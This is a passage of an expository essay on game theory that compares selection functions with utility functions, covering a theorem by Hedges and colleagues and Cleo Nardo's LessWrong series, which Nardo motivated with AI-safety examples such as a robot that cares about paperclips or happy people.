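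Selection functions don't avoid redescription either. Suppose Ruth wants to vote as Sam does, whoever wins. If Sam votes for A and Tess for B, she should vote for A, and if they swap, she should vote for B. But her vote decides the winner in both cases, so her context is the same and any selection function returns the same votes in both. To describe her goal, the modeller has to include Sam's vote in the result, as Hedges and colleagues did for the two people meeting in New York.

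### Turning any such game into payoffs of 0 and 1

The third row of the table is the basis of a theorem by Hedges and colleagues. The theorem covers any game in which every player's selection function always returns at least one move. It constructs a new game in which, in each profile, a player gets 1 if her move is one that her selection function returns in her context, and 0 otherwise. The Nash equilibria of the new game are exactly the selection equilibria of the old one, as long as nobody chooses at random.

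If everybody gets 1, nobody can do better, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. If Ruth gets 0, her selection function must return some other move. Her context depends only on what the others chose, so switching to that move leaves it unchanged and raises her payoff to 1, which means the profile is not a Nash equilibrium. The Nash equilibria are therefore the profiles in which everybody gets 1, and these are the selection equilibria by definition.

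A payoff of 1 in the new game means that the player had no better move, even if she didn't get what she wanted. When three players who each want to be in the minority split two to one, all three get 1, although only one is in the minority.

The translation makes it possible to study random choices, which selection functions don't yet handle in general. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium if players may choose at random, so the translated version of matching pennies has one even though the original has none. In an example from Hedges and colleagues, Ruth wants A to win and votes for A, Sam wants B to win and votes for B, and Tess, a Keynesian player, can vote at random with any probability, since she always ends up on the winning side.

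The theorem doesn't cover random choices themselves, and the translation can change them when players care about some results more than others. Suppose meeting at the ballet is worth 3 to Ruth and 1 to Sam, meeting at the football is worth 1 to Ruth and 3 to Sam, and being apart is worth nothing to either. In the equilibrium with random choices, each goes to their own favourite event three-quarters of the time, and they meet 37.5 percent of the time. After the translation, every meeting is worth 1 to each of them, so each tosses a fair coin and they meet half the time.

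The same loss occurs when players face risk. Suppose Ruth gets *V* if A wins and *a* if she has backed the winner, as in the models of voters who like to win. Her utility again depends on both her move and the result. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B wins whatever she does, a 10 percent chance that A does, and a 10 percent chance that her vote decides.

| | V = 10, a = 1 | V = 1, a = 1 |
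|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of voting for A | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of voting for B | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Ruth votes for A in the first case and B in the second. But if she knew her context, she would vote the same way in both cases, so the same selection function describes her in both. It records which moves she accepts, but not how much she cares.

Hedges and colleagues note that a result can itself be a probability distribution. But a selection function for such results would have to weigh probabilities against each other, which requires something like V and *a*. Utility functions handle this directly. For a Keynesian player, the expected utility of a vote is the probability that its candidate wins.

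### Where do a player's preferences belong?

A similar argument took place on the web forum LessWrong, where Cleo Nardo wrote a series that includes *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]*. Nardo was interested in the safety of AI systems and used the example of a robot that might care about paperclips or about happy people. One could describe the robot's context as a function from its options to amounts of utility. Nardo prefers a function from its options to possible futures of the world, with the robot's preferences in its selection function, and gives four reasons:

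1. The description then matches the physical situation, with the robot in one part and its surroundings in the other. Otherwise all robots look alike and seem to behave differently only because their surroundings differ.
2. It doesn't suggest that the world contains utilities, when it contains only things like paperclips and people.
3. One can study the two parts separately, by examining the surroundings and by watching what the robot does when they change. A context made of utilities already contains the robot's preferences, so an experimenter can't vary it freely.
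4. It avoids real numbers, which can take infinitely many digits to write down.

One commenter objected that utility maximisers can reproduce most of the behaviour the theory is meant to add, and had yet to hear which question in AI safety needed it. The commenter also replied to the fourth reason that a utility function needs only finitely many digits when there are finitely many options and results. The values 0 and 1 are enough for Tess.

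The other three are good reasons to keep preferences out of the context, but they don't count against utility functions. A robot can have a utility function that rates futures of the world and choose the option that leads to the best one. Nardo allows for this, and treats whether a player has such a function as a further fact to discover. A footnote in the second part also gives the point about Keynesian players in general form: whether someone cares only about consequences depends on whether her own choice counts as one.

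Nardo's better argument, which Hedges also makes, is that selection functions let one treat several players as a single player. Nardo made this argument after agreeing with a reader that the mathematics was rather trivial. The combined player's move is a profile, with one move for each member, and its selection function returns the equilibria. In Nardo's example, Angelica is looking after her cousin Tommy, and each has a cookie. If both are awake or both are asleep, each keeps one. If only Angelica is awake, she takes both, and if only Tommy is awake, he causes mayhem and gets them both into trouble. The only equilibrium is for both to be awake.

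No utility function on the pair's move and its result can describe which profiles are equilibria. If the children ended up with one cookie each whatever they did, every profile would be an equilibrium, so the function would have to rate all profiles equally when each child has one cookie. In the actual game, the children get one cookie each if both are awake or both are asleep, but only the first is an equilibrium, because if both were asleep, Angelica would wake up and steal Tommy's cookie. Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends on the whole context, including what would have happened if one child had moved differently. So the pair needs a selection function, even though each child maximises a utility.
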